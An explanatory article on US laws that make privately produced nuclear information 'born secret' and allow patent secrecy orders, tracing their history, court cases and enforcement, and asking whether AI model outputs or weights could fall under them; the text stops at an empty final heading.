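# Born-secret nuclear information and patent secrecy orders: government control of privately produced ideas, and whether it could reach AI algorithms

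## How can a government make a private person's idea secret?

The United States government ordinarily keeps secret its own information, such as war plans, intelligence reports and the designs of weapons that the armed forces have paid for. Two statutes extend secrecy to ideas that the government neither produced nor paid for. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons and the materials that fuel them is "born secret", meaning that it is secret by law from the moment anyone creates it, without any official decision. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials issue a secrecy order on a patent application. The order withholds the patent and forbids disclosure of the invention.

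Congress passed the first version of the nuclear law in 1946 and the patent law in 1951. For most of their history, these laws mattered mainly to physicists, engineers and cryptographers. Progress in artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether these powers, or new ones modelled on them, could cover an algorithmic discovery, meaning a new method of building or training AI that makes it more capable or achieves the same capability with less computing power.

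### The ordinary rule

Most official secrets rest on a presidential order rather than on a statute. President Obama signed the current one, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009, and the White House's *21st Century Government* page carries its text. To classify information is to mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret and restrict who may see it. Officials may do so under the order only if four conditions hold at once:

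- An official with authority to classify makes the decision.
- The information belongs to the government, is under government control or is "produced by or for" the government.
- It falls within one of eight subject categories.
- The official judges that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The ownership condition is the main reason the order does not cover private ideas. The subject categories alone would not exclude them, since they include cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which could cover a good deal of university physics or commercial software. A chemist working at home with her own money may well discover something in that category, but no official can classify it under the order because it does not belong to the government. The order's definition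 of "information" also includes the ownership limit, so knowledge outside the government's hands does not count as information under the order.

The order can apply to private people working under a government contract or grant, because it covers information "produced by or for" the government. If contractors or grantees come up with something they believe needs classification, they must protect it and promptly send it to the agency concerned, which then has 30 days to decide. A laboratory working under a defence contract may therefore have its results classified, but the order would not cover the same laboratory's work on the same problem if a private foundation funded it and the laboratory had no access to secrets.

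A separate clause forbids classifying basic scientific research information that is not clearly related to national security. This clause matters mainly for government-funded research, since the order already excludes privately generated information (information produced without government funding, contract or access to secrets). Its protection is limited because the officials who classify information also decide whether it is clearly related to national security.

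The order's penalties likewise apply only to government officers and employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They include reprimand, suspension without pay and loss of access to classified information. The order has no penalty for someone who never worked for the government or received its money. Such a person may still face criminal charges for possessing a leaked document, but that document contains the government's secrets rather than her own ideas.

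In the late 1970s, the ownership limit prevented the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, from classifying the measures private power companies used to protect their plants and fuel against sabotage. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the executive order then in force let the commission classify government programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials, but the companies' plans were not a government programme. The commission had to ask Congress for a new power, which Congress granted in 1980.

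Executive Order 13526 remains in force. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises classification, announced new procedures for declassification appeals. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) describes the rules for classification as "defined by Executive Order 13526". The reforms under discussion point towards less secrecy. An executive order of March 2025 required agencies to look for over-classification in their own policies, according to a letter from the NRC (2025) to the White House budget office. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists structural reform of the classification system among the subjects the advisory board is studying.

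### Two exceptions

The first exception is a law that makes a whole subject secret. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data for information on nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material for energy, unless officials have declassified it. Executive Order 13526 expressly leaves this category unchanged. Quist identifies two unique features of the category. Information enters it because of its content, without any official act, so strictly speaking the government can only take information out. The government also need not own or control the information. The Act forbids sharing such an idea with unauthorised people, though not having it, and Quist notes that an author without a security clearance could end up barred from possessing her own work. In Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held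 Info* (2001), Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists wrote that if a citizen thought up a nuclear weapon design and scribbled it on a napkin, the government could, hypothetically, claim a lawful right to seize the napkin.

The second exception applies to patent applications on any subject. Under Congress' *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a secrecy order depends on an official's opinion that disclosure of the invention "might" be detrimental to national security. This is a looser standard than the executive order's, which requires a reasonable expectation of damage that somebody can describe. The Act deals separately with inventions in which the government has a property interest and those in which it has none. Secrecy orders on inventions without a government interest are called John Doe orders, and they are the ones that apply to private ideas. The current version in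 the U.S. Code, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, keeps that division and covers publication of the application as well as the grant of the patent.

An inventor can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, though she then goes without the patent. A physicist working on weapon design cannot avoid the Restricted Data rule this way, because it covers the subject wherever she writes about it. The inventor also gets notice, since an official must issue an order identifying the invention she must not disclose, whereas Restricted Data can be created without anyone noticing, including its author. The Energy Department has softened this in practice. Quist records that its 1998 regulations require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally and in writing before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. However, that is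 the department's own rule, and the statutory definition has no such condition.

Aftergood counted these two Acts as the only cases in which the government asserts national security controls over private information. He was right about secrecy in the strict sense, but his count leaves out export control, the licensing of goods, software and technical information sent abroad or shared with foreign nationals. Export control can also stop a private person from passing on what she knows, though it does not make the information secret at home.

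### Prior restraint and later punishment

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to silence a private author, because it forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". American courts are most hostile to prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. The English jurist William Blackstone drew this distinction in the eighteenth century, before the Constitution was written. He held that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that a writer who publishes something unlawful must take the consequences.

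In the leading American case, *Near v. Minnesota*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota statute that let judges suppress a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A publisher who then resumed in a manner the judge didn't find acceptable could be fined or imprisoned for contempt. The Supreme Court called this "the essence of censorship." According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*, the case began when the county attorney went to court to shut down the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet that had attacked the city's police chief.

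Chief Justice Hughes added that the protection against prior restraint is not absolute. In wartime, he wrote, nobody would question a government's power to stop a newspaper from printing "the sailing dates of transports" or the strength and position of troops. He also listed obscenity and incitement to violence as exceptions. Hughes said none of these applied to the *Saturday Press*, so the wartime exception was a passing remark and not part of the ruling. It has still shaped later arguments about national security. A troopship's sailing date is a narrow example because it is a single fact that an enemy can use at once, and disclosing it can kill people within days.

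Forty years later the government tried to fit a much larger body of material into that exception. In June 1971 it sought injunctions, court orders forbidding an act, to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In its own opinion, only a few paragraphs long, the Court held that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome it. The Court did not explain what would overcome it.

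In separate opinions in the Pentagon Papers case, the justices disagreed about when the government could block publication. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought it could never enjoin the publication of news. William Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a transport ship already at sea. He accepted that the government might be justified in suppressing information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust," even in peacetime, but he saw nothing that serious in the case. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, wrote what lawyers now usually treat as the test. Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, but he could not conclude that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. That wording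 excludes harm that depends on a long chain of other people's decisions, harm that takes a decade to arrive, and setbacks from which the country can recover.

This test may not apply in the same way to private ideas, for two reasons. First, the Pentagon Papers were the government's own historical documents, and Douglas remarked that nothing in them was more recent than 1968, whereas a reader can use a working technical method. Second, White rested his vote partly on the absence of "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization" for a restraint, and Thurgood Marshall objected that the executive was asking judges for a power that Congress had refused to grant. Congress passed both the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act, so a publisher who defied either could not rely on those two opinions as confidently.

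The government may still be able to prosecute a publisher after failing to get an injunction. White stressed that the newspapers might face prosecution, and wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts too weak to support a prior restraint. One of the statutes he cited makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and code-breaking, with up to ten years in prison. Marshall listed the Atomic Energy Act's penalties for disclosing Restricted Data alongside the espionage laws.

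With an injunction, a judge decides before the text is published, sometimes within days and on sealed evidence, and anyone who disobeys the order is in contempt of court. Under a criminal statute, the author can publish and risk prosecution, but prosecutors must then prove every element of the offence, and the defendant can have a jury. Marshall observed that the executive may well find an injunction more convenient. But an injunction is useful only while the information is still contained, and White doubted that one could achieve much in a case where publication had already begun. The threat of prison still has some deterrent effect after that point, though it cannot make the information secret again.

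A patent secrecy order is a prior restraint in the ordinary sense of the words, because it forbids disclosure in advance. But an official rather than a judge issues it, and it binds the inventor before any court has weighed the harm of disclosure. Aftergood wrote in 2001 that no court had tested the constitutionality of either the patent secrecy law or the born-secret rule.

### Trade secrets

Trade secrecy is different from secrecy imposed by the government. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law protects the owner against people who steal the information or break a promise to keep it confidential, and a court may order a former employee not to disclose it. Such an order also forbids speech in advance, but it enforces one private party's rights against another. In *Near*, the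 Court expressly did not address injunctions that protect private rights, and in 1971 White drew a similar line between a copyright holder's suit and the government's request to stop the newspapers from publishing.

The owner of a trade secret can give it up at will. Its protection ends once the information becomes generally known, and it does not stop a rival from using the same information after discovering it independently. Official secrecy is much harder to lose, since under Executive Order 13526 a leak does not by itself declassify information. The order also bars officials from using classification to "restrain competition", which is much of the purpose of a trade secret. An AI company that keeps a new training method as a trade secret can publish it or license it to a competitor without government permission. A secrecy order would take that choice away from the company, and a born-secret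 rule would also take it away from a competitor that had discovered the method independently.

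## How does the Atomic Energy Act make information secret at birth?

The born-secret rule rests on the definition of Restricted Data in the U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions*. Restricted Data covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. The definition applies regardless of who created the data, who paid for the work, what sources the author used or whether disclosure would do any harm.

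### How much "all data" takes in

Other definitions in the same section broaden the category. The "design" of a weapon includes its drawings, its specifications, and the research and development data behind them, and "research and development" includes theoretical analysis. A page of equations can therefore count as design data even if its author has no laboratory and does not intend to build anything. "Atomic energy" includes energy from any nuclear transformation, so the category covers data on hydrogen bombs as well as fission bombs. The government may also add new substances to the list of special nuclear materials, which makes data on producing them Restricted Data. A missile or aircraft that carries a weapon does not count as part of it, however, if the two can be separated.

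The same section defines "defense information", the Act's term for ordinary military secrets. Information fits this definition only if an agency with authority to classify has determined that it does. The definition of Restricted Data has no such requirement. This contrast is probably the best textual support for the view that the Act makes information secret without any official act.

Congress defined Restricted Data very broadly and relied on officials to remove information from the category. Even a conclusion that someone draws entirely from library books is data "concerning" its subject. Read literally, the part of the definition on energy would also cover how every civilian nuclear power station works.

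### Declassification as the only way out

The U.S. Code's *§ 2161. Policy of Commission* and the section after it govern how data leaves the category. The Commission was the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that Congress created in 1946, and its powers over nuclear secrets have since passed to the Energy Department. The department must keep the whole category under continuous review and declassify data that it finds can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security." If the data relates mainly to the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any disagreement.

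Information can also leave the Restricted Data category but remain classified. The Energy and Defense Departments may jointly move information on the military use of nuclear weapons into a class that officials call Formerly Restricted Data. A similar process exists for intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes. Since 2013 the departments have been able to move information back.

Information can remain legally secret after it is published. Under the Energy Department's rules, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything (Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, as of July 2026). If the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, a senior official considers whether to declassify the information. Meanwhile, people with access to Restricted Data must not comment on whether something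 in the open literature is secret or accurate, since a comment could show a foreign reader which published claims are right.

### Crimes, injunctions and patents

The criminal penalties depend heavily on the offender's state of mind. The U.S. Code's *§ 2274. Communication of Restricted Data* and the next section apply to anyone. A separate offence, in *§ 2277. Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies mainly to insiders, and FindLaw's copy of that section gives the penalty.

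| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison; fines of up to $100,000 |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it | Reason to believe that the data will be used for either purpose | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
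| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison; fines of up to $100,000 |
| Communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Present and former officials, service members, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

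Until 1969 the most serious of these offences could carry the death penalty. The first two apply to people who have the data "lawfully or unlawfully", so working out the data independently is no defence. The foreign nation that gains an advantage does not have to be an enemy.

None of these offences covers a private author who shares Restricted Data without a harmful purpose and without reason to expect harmful use. The insider offence covers such sharing, but its penalty is only a fine, and it applies to outsiders only if they conspire to communicate or receive the data. Much would therefore depend on what "reason to believe" means for someone who publishes worldwide. A prosecutor could argue that a foreign weapons programme is bound to read a useful paper on bomb physics. The author could reply that the statute requires reason to believe that the data "will be" used to do harm, not merely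 that it might be.

Two short sections that follow the U.S. Code's *§ 2278b. Photographing, etc., of Commission installations; penalty* give the government more options. One preserves other laws, so prosecutors can also use the espionage statutes. The other lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction whenever the Energy Department judges that someone has violated the Act or the department's regulations, or is about to. This section requires the department to show the court that the violation has happened or is coming, but not that damage would follow. It provides the kind of express authorisation that Justice White found missing in the Pentagon Papers case, although it doesn't settle whether a particular injunction would satisfy the First Amendment. The government has sued only one unwilling private party under the Act, *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

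The Act also removes one commercial reward for weapons research by barring patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. If an invention has both civilian and weapons uses, the inventor can patent it but gets no rights over its use in weapons. Congress revoked existing weapons patents and promised their owners just compensation.

A less familiar clause requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to send the government a complete description, even if they don't want a patent. They must do this within 180 days of first having reason to believe that it is useful in this way. Filing a patent application within that time removes the duty, but the patent office must then give the Energy Department access to the application. The department must keep both the descriptions and the applications confidential.

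### From wartime secrecy to the 1954 Act

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before the government did. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. By February 1939, according to Quist, Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist at Columbia University, was asking colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their results. The effort failed that year, partly because of trouble communicating with the French group. In April 1940 an admiral observing a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing.

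They did so within weeks. From June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones only to a small number of researchers. The papers were to appear later with their original dates, so the scientists would keep credit for being first. One paper withheld that year reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

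The Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the bomb, replaced this voluntary system with a compulsory one. People could see only the information they needed for their own tasks. For the first time in the United States, such controls covered large numbers of people at private companies and universities. Quist suggests that this experience made peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists who would have found them unacceptable before the war.

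Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two. In early 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada, and members of Congress worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect such information. The final Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, dropped the distinction and put nearly all atomic energy information into a new category called Restricted Data.

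Under the 1946 Act, atomic energy was a government monopoly. The Act moved control of every aspect of it from the Army to the civilian commission, and private people could generally see Restricted Data only if they needed it for defence work. The patent ban was wider than it is now, because U.S. Congress' *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* (1946) also barred patents on inventions useful solely in producing fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors. The Act left so little room for private nuclear work that applying the same secrecy rule to government and private authors would rarely have had practical consequences.

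That changed with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. American companies wanted to build power reactors, and in December 1953 President Eisenhower had proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. Congress added "industrial progress" and "public understanding" to the Act's reasons for spreading information. It also relaxed the test for declassification. The commission could previously release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security", but now could if publication posed no "undue risk". In 1955 the commission began issuing permits that let companies use Restricted Data for civilian applications in their own business.

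Congress barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, adding the word "design" to the part on weapons. A definition written under a government monopoly now applied in an industry with private reactor companies, laboratories and investors.

### Did Congress mean to cover private ideas?

The government has argued that the Act applies to private work from the moment of its creation. The text supports this reading fairly well. "All data" contains no exception, the Act provides ways to remove information from the category but none to add it, and the criminal provisions apply to people who hold the data lawfully. Quist explains that the rule is based on the assumption that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it needs control before any official has had time to look at it.

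The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), holds that the drafters of the 1946 Act did not foresee this reading. Some features of the Act fit his view. It never uses the phrase "born classified" or explicitly calls Restricted Data "classified". As Quist notes, readers have to infer that from the provisions on declassification. The main subject in 1946 was secrets that the government already held, and a legislator who wanted to protect them could vote for the words "all data" without thinking about an outsider who might work out the same things alone.

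But the drafters' expectations in 1946 may not decide what the present Act means. Congress re-enacted nearly the same definition in 1954, when it was bringing private companies into the field, and it could have added an exception for their work. The duty to report inventions also applies to "any person", which suggests that Congress had outside inventors in mind, at least for patents. This evidence is not conclusive, and no court has finally settled the question. Congress could have expected private inventors to report reactor improvements without having decided that a theorist's unpublished calculation is already a state secret.

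### The Energy Department's regulation

For more than fifty years, officials applied the rule without a published regulation on classifying Restricted Data. The Department of Energy issued the first version of Part 1045 in 1998 and replaced it with the present text in 2018. The department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) cites the Atomic Energy Act as the basis for the department's authority over Restricted Data throughout the government.

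The regulation adds a test of harm that the statutory definition lacks. Under the version in the eCFR, new information "must fall under the definition" and its unauthorised release must be reasonably likely to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. The director of the department's Office of Classification considers, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group to develop a weapon, and whether publication would benefit public discussion or economic growth. The director cannot classify the information if the need for secrecy is in significant doubt, and no one may use the category to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment.

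The current text still requires a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary for privately generated information. The department must then announce in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it has made a decision, but it need not reveal details.

These rules are hard to square with a statute under which the information is already secret. Quist objected to similar wording in the 1998 version because it implied that an official has the power to "classify" Restricted Data, when the Act gives officials only the power to declassify it. He wrote that in practice officials ask whether new information meets the definition and then whether they can release it at once. The current regulation partly resolves the conflict by presuming that new information that meets the definition is classified until the director has decided. But it does not explain how that presumption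 applies to private work, where only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make the decision.

The safeguards are also easier to remove than the statute. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made many of the department's regulations expire unless it renewed them, with Part 1045 due to expire in five years. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving objections, but an identical proposal was still pending that month, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 lapsed, the requirement for a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would end, but the statutory definition of Restricted Data would remain.

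### A physicist working alone

Suppose a university physicist combines information from published papers and derives a result about how a nuclear weapon works. She has never held a security clearance or seen secret documents, and she has no government grant or contract for the work.

The result is Restricted Data if it concerns weapon design, even if every paper she used is unclassified. Under the regulation in eCFR, combining two unclassified facts in a particular way can produce a classified statement. A large collection of unclassified items can also become classified because of its selection, arrangement or completeness. Officials presume that basic physics is unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and some material properties that are useful mainly to weapon designers are Restricted Data. Her result is therefore much less likely to be classified if it is general physics that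 also applies to weapons than if it has little use outside them.

On the government's reading of the statute, the result became secret when she derived it. This would be true even if she never wrote it down, because the regulation defines information as facts, data or knowledge, regardless of the medium that holds them. If the Secretary signed a decision six months later, the signature would confirm that the result had been secret all along. Someone who read the regulation's word "classify" literally could argue that a private result becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs. The difference matters if she told anyone about the result during those six months.

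She may keep thinking about the problem, since the Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data. The risk lies in sharing the result, and showing a draft to a student or emailing it to a co-author counts as communication, just as journal publication does. If she wants to publish, the regulation requires her to submit the text to the government for prepublication review. This requirement applies to "any person" whose text potentially contains Restricted Data, with or without a clearance. Because the Act allows injunctions against violations of regulations, the government could ask a court to stop her from publishing without review, even if it could not prove that she had committed a crime.

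She can also write to the Office of Classification with a question. The regulation requires the director to make every effort to reply within 60 days and forbids retribution against anyone who asks. If the office says her result is secret, she may propose declassifying it. However, the formal procedure for challenging a decision, with its deadlines and appeals, is open only to people who already have access to Restricted Data. If her result also counts as a useful discovery under the patent provisions, she has 180 days to report it.

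It would be hard for her to know whether her work was secret without asking, because her notebook has no classification marking. She can't consult the detailed guides that officials use to classify documents, since agencies must restrict even the unclassified ones to people who need them for their work. The department's booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* helps readers recognise unmarked Restricted Data, but it describes itself as "an awareness tool" and not a classification guide. She could learn from it that she was working in a sensitive area, but not whether a particular equation was secret. That uncertainty is one source of the constitutional objection that the law is too vague.

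Not knowing that the result was Restricted Data might not protect her from prosecution, either. The offences that apply to outsiders depend on her intent, or on what she has reason to believe others will do with the data. Unlike the insider offence, they do not expressly require her to know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. She could ask the department for its view of the result. But if it replied that publication would help other countries to build weapons and she published anyway, prosecutors could use the letter as evidence that she had reason to expect this.

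## When has the born-secret rule been applied to private researchers?

The government has rarely confronted private researchers over Restricted Data. It has usually tried to bring them under a permit or contract first, so that its control rested on their agreement as well as on the Atomic Energy Act. No private author is known to have been prosecuted for disclosing her own work.

Much of the evidence on the early cases comes from *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations. One of the committee's subcommittees spent nine months examining how far the government could classify, restrict or claim ownership of privately generated information. The subcommittee commissioned a history of the born-secret rule from Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, who drew on the Atomic Energy Commission's internal minutes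 and letters.

### Private centrifuge research in the 1960s

In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the commission that there was "considerable indication" Congress had meant the Act to cover private work. He admitted that this reading had difficulties and suggested that Congress could settle the doubt by amending the definition of Restricted Data. The commission passed the letter to Congress, which did nothing. Through the 1950s the commission kept all work on Restricted Data under contracts or access permits, so it never had to test its power over anyone else.

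In 1960 several American companies wanted to start research on gas centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium. The commission feared that centrifuges would let other countries make weapons material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. But private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work, and a ban would have put American companies at a disadvantage. The commission's staff proposed giving companies access to the government's data if they followed the security rules, handed over their technical results and licensed their inventions to the government. The staff noticed that a company could avoid these obligations by not asking for the data.

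The commission closed that gap in April 1961 by amending its regulation to apply the permit terms to centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired." Hewlett read this as an implicit use of the born-secret rule, because the amendment made sense only if private centrifuge research was certain to produce Restricted Data.

By 1963 the staff doubted that the regulation was enough, because some companies were developing devices for non-nuclear purposes that could also help produce weapons material. The staff drafted a new regulation, Part 26, under which anyone with privately generated Restricted Data would need a permit to share it. In the 1964 draft, the staff openly claimed power over people who had never taken part in government atomic energy work.

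The commission approved the draft in 1965 on condition that its staff consult the Justice Department. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer there, doubted that the Act covered private data. He thought controlling private ideas was such a drastic step that Congress would have mentioned it explicitly. He read the commission's duty to control the spread of Restricted Data as a statement of policy, not a grant of power. He thought the sections on access to data concerned contractors and licensees, and the criminal sections concerned treason and conspiracy. Franklin Parks, the commission's expert, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit", but replied that Barrett had ignored the intense public concern to protect the secret of the bomb when Congress passed the 1946 Act. The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation, provided that it no longer mentioned criminal penalties.

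When the commission published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the proposal's legal basis "fragile support" for such a limit on private people's rights. The association also considered the proposal an unconstitutional interference with free speech, and the American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint. The commission revised the text but was still unsure of its authority in January 1969, when it sent the question to outside lawyers again, and it never issued Part 26.

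### KMS Fusion

Later in 1969, KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the commission about using lasers to release energy by nuclear fusion. Some of the physics overlapped with that of hydrogen bombs. *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) records the recollections of Brueckner, the physicist behind the idea, who was a consultant to KMS and later joined its subsidiary, KMS Fusion.

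Brueckner recalled that commission officials told him in 1969 that his work was classified and that he had to stop. He and Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS, appealed to the commissioners, who let the company continue. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the commission returned to its 1950s practice of using a no-cost contract, under which the government paid nothing but gained a legal basis to control what the company disclosed. Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months and thought the commission had been strict but fair, although Wellerstein noted that letters from the time give a different impression. Brueckner had been upset in 1972, when scientists from a government laboratory published material that classification had kept out of his own papers.

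His patent took much longer. He applied in July 1970, and that October the patent office put the application under a secrecy order, which lasted four years. The office then refused the patent because it considered the invention useful only in an atomic weapon. The Energy Department supported Brueckner in his appeal, and in June 1980 a federal appeals court reversed the refusal because the invention had other uses. He got the patent in October 1981.

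KMS announced its first fusion results in a May 1974 press release, according to Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). By 1976 it was doing laser-fusion research under a government contract. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the company had fully met the terms of that contract and of another in 1977.

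KMS is a poor test of the government's power over purely private ideas. Brueckner had learned weapon secrets as a consultant to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and had studied laser fusion with a commission grant before KMS took it up. A Los Alamos scientist accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied this but accepted that his knowledge of hydrogen bombs had in some way influenced his designs. The commission could therefore argue that it was protecting its own secrets.

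### SILEX and the patent files

The SILEX case fits the born-secret rule better. SILEX Systems, an Australian company, developed a way of enriching uranium with lasers, and the American company USEC acquired it. On 26 June 2001 the Energy Department announced that it had classified some of the privately generated information about the process. Officials explained that the process could help produce material for weapons as well as power stations. According to Secrecy News, the government had not used the Atomic Energy Act in this way for over twenty years.

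The public notice of the decision was the first under the department's 1998 regulation. A department official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision, so no court examined it. Their consent is weak evidence of how a journalist or an academic would respond, because a company that hopes to sell enrichment technology in the United States needs the government's goodwill.

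Officials do not always classify information as soon as it is created, even in uranium enrichment. Quist describes a departmental procedure under which research on new enrichment methods (those other than gaseous diffusion and gas centrifuges) can remain unclassified until it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. The procedure lets researchers explore speculative ideas openly, but they may lose control of their work just as it becomes valuable.

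The department has probably applied the rule to more private inventors through the patent office than in these better-known cases. In 1979 it sponsored the renewal of secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, and it told the House Committee on Government Operations that all of its orders on such applications involved Restricted Data. The orders had lasted eleven years on average. Some owners may have had government contracts or access to secrets, so we don't know how many of the 76 inventions were purely private.

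### Threats without prosecutions

In views attached to the 1980 report, Representative Paul McCloskey described nine people whose writings the Energy Department had classified after they wrote them. Six worked for the government and three were private citizens. McCloskey wrote that all nine had believed in good faith that their material was already public. One of the private citizens was Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student who found a document on weapon design in the Los Alamos public library in 1978 and wrote a paper about it. The other two wrote texts at the centre of the dispute over *The Progressive*.

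The Justice Department considered criminal charges for many months. Witnesses from the department and the FBI told Congress in March 1980 that they had little hope of convicting private citizens, because prosecutors would have to prove the required state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, an Energy Department lawyer, whether the threat of the law was more useful to his department than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true" but denied that it was a deliberate policy. The threat of prosecution in the *Progressive* affair ended on 4 September 1980, when the government's decision not to prosecute anyone was announced in court.

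McCloskey, a former prosecutor, concluded that the government was using an unclear law to frighten scientists into silence. Congressman Wilson, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, thought the law was adequate and blamed the FBI and the Justice Department for failing to enforce it. At the time, prosecutors had never charged a private author under the law, and they probably didn't charge one in the next two decades either. According to Aftergood, the rule's constitutionality was still untested in 2001, and a defendant in a contested prosecution would almost certainly have challenged it.

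The committee made detailed findings about patent secrecy and cryptography but left its findings and recommendations on Restricted Data for a later report. The settlement in the *Progressive* case had just released about 95 percent of the secret court papers, and the Justice Department had not delivered them before the committee's deadline. The committee warned that, without prosecutions, the Energy Department might be left with "a virtually unenforceable Atomic Energy Act."

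The committee also concluded from the department's testimony that private citizens could not be punished for possessing Restricted Data or required to submit it for clearance. The second point conflicts with the department's current rule on prepublication review. The department opposed any major change to the Act and considered the born-secret rule as vital against nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war.

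McCloskey introduced a bill to exclude lawfully published data, and anything derived from it, from the definition of Restricted Data. The rule would then not have covered a physicist who worked out a weapon principle from published papers. The bill would also have allowed private citizens to be punished only if they specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Neither change is in the law today.

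### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

The definition of Restricted Data does not mention an author, so an AI model's answer could meet it just as a physicist's notes could. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model giving instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources. The essay says there is "a high chance" of liability and suggests that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

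It is easier to argue that a model's answer could be Restricted Data than that anyone would be liable for it. A model cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to charge its developer or a user and prove that the defendant intended harm or had reason to expect it. A developer would have a good defence if it had tested its model and blocked dangerous answers, and a weaker one if it had ignored a specific warning from the Energy Department. An injunction would be easier to seek because it does not require proof of a guilty state of mind.

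The department's regulation is also poorly suited to AI models. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary cannot personally review an answer that a model produces in seconds, in a conversation that no official will see. A developer could not send every answer to the government for review before the user reads it, either. The user may not realise that an answer is secret. She could lawfully keep it, but would take a legal risk by passing it on.

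Princeton CITP suggests that the law might treat open and closed models differently. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can block a type of answer once a problem appears. With an open model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and the developer cannot recall them. If such a model reliably produced Restricted Data, the government could argue that the weights themselves were "data concerning" nuclear weapons. That would be a very broad reading of the phrase, since nearly everything in the weights would be unrelated to weapons.

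### Testing models for nuclear risk

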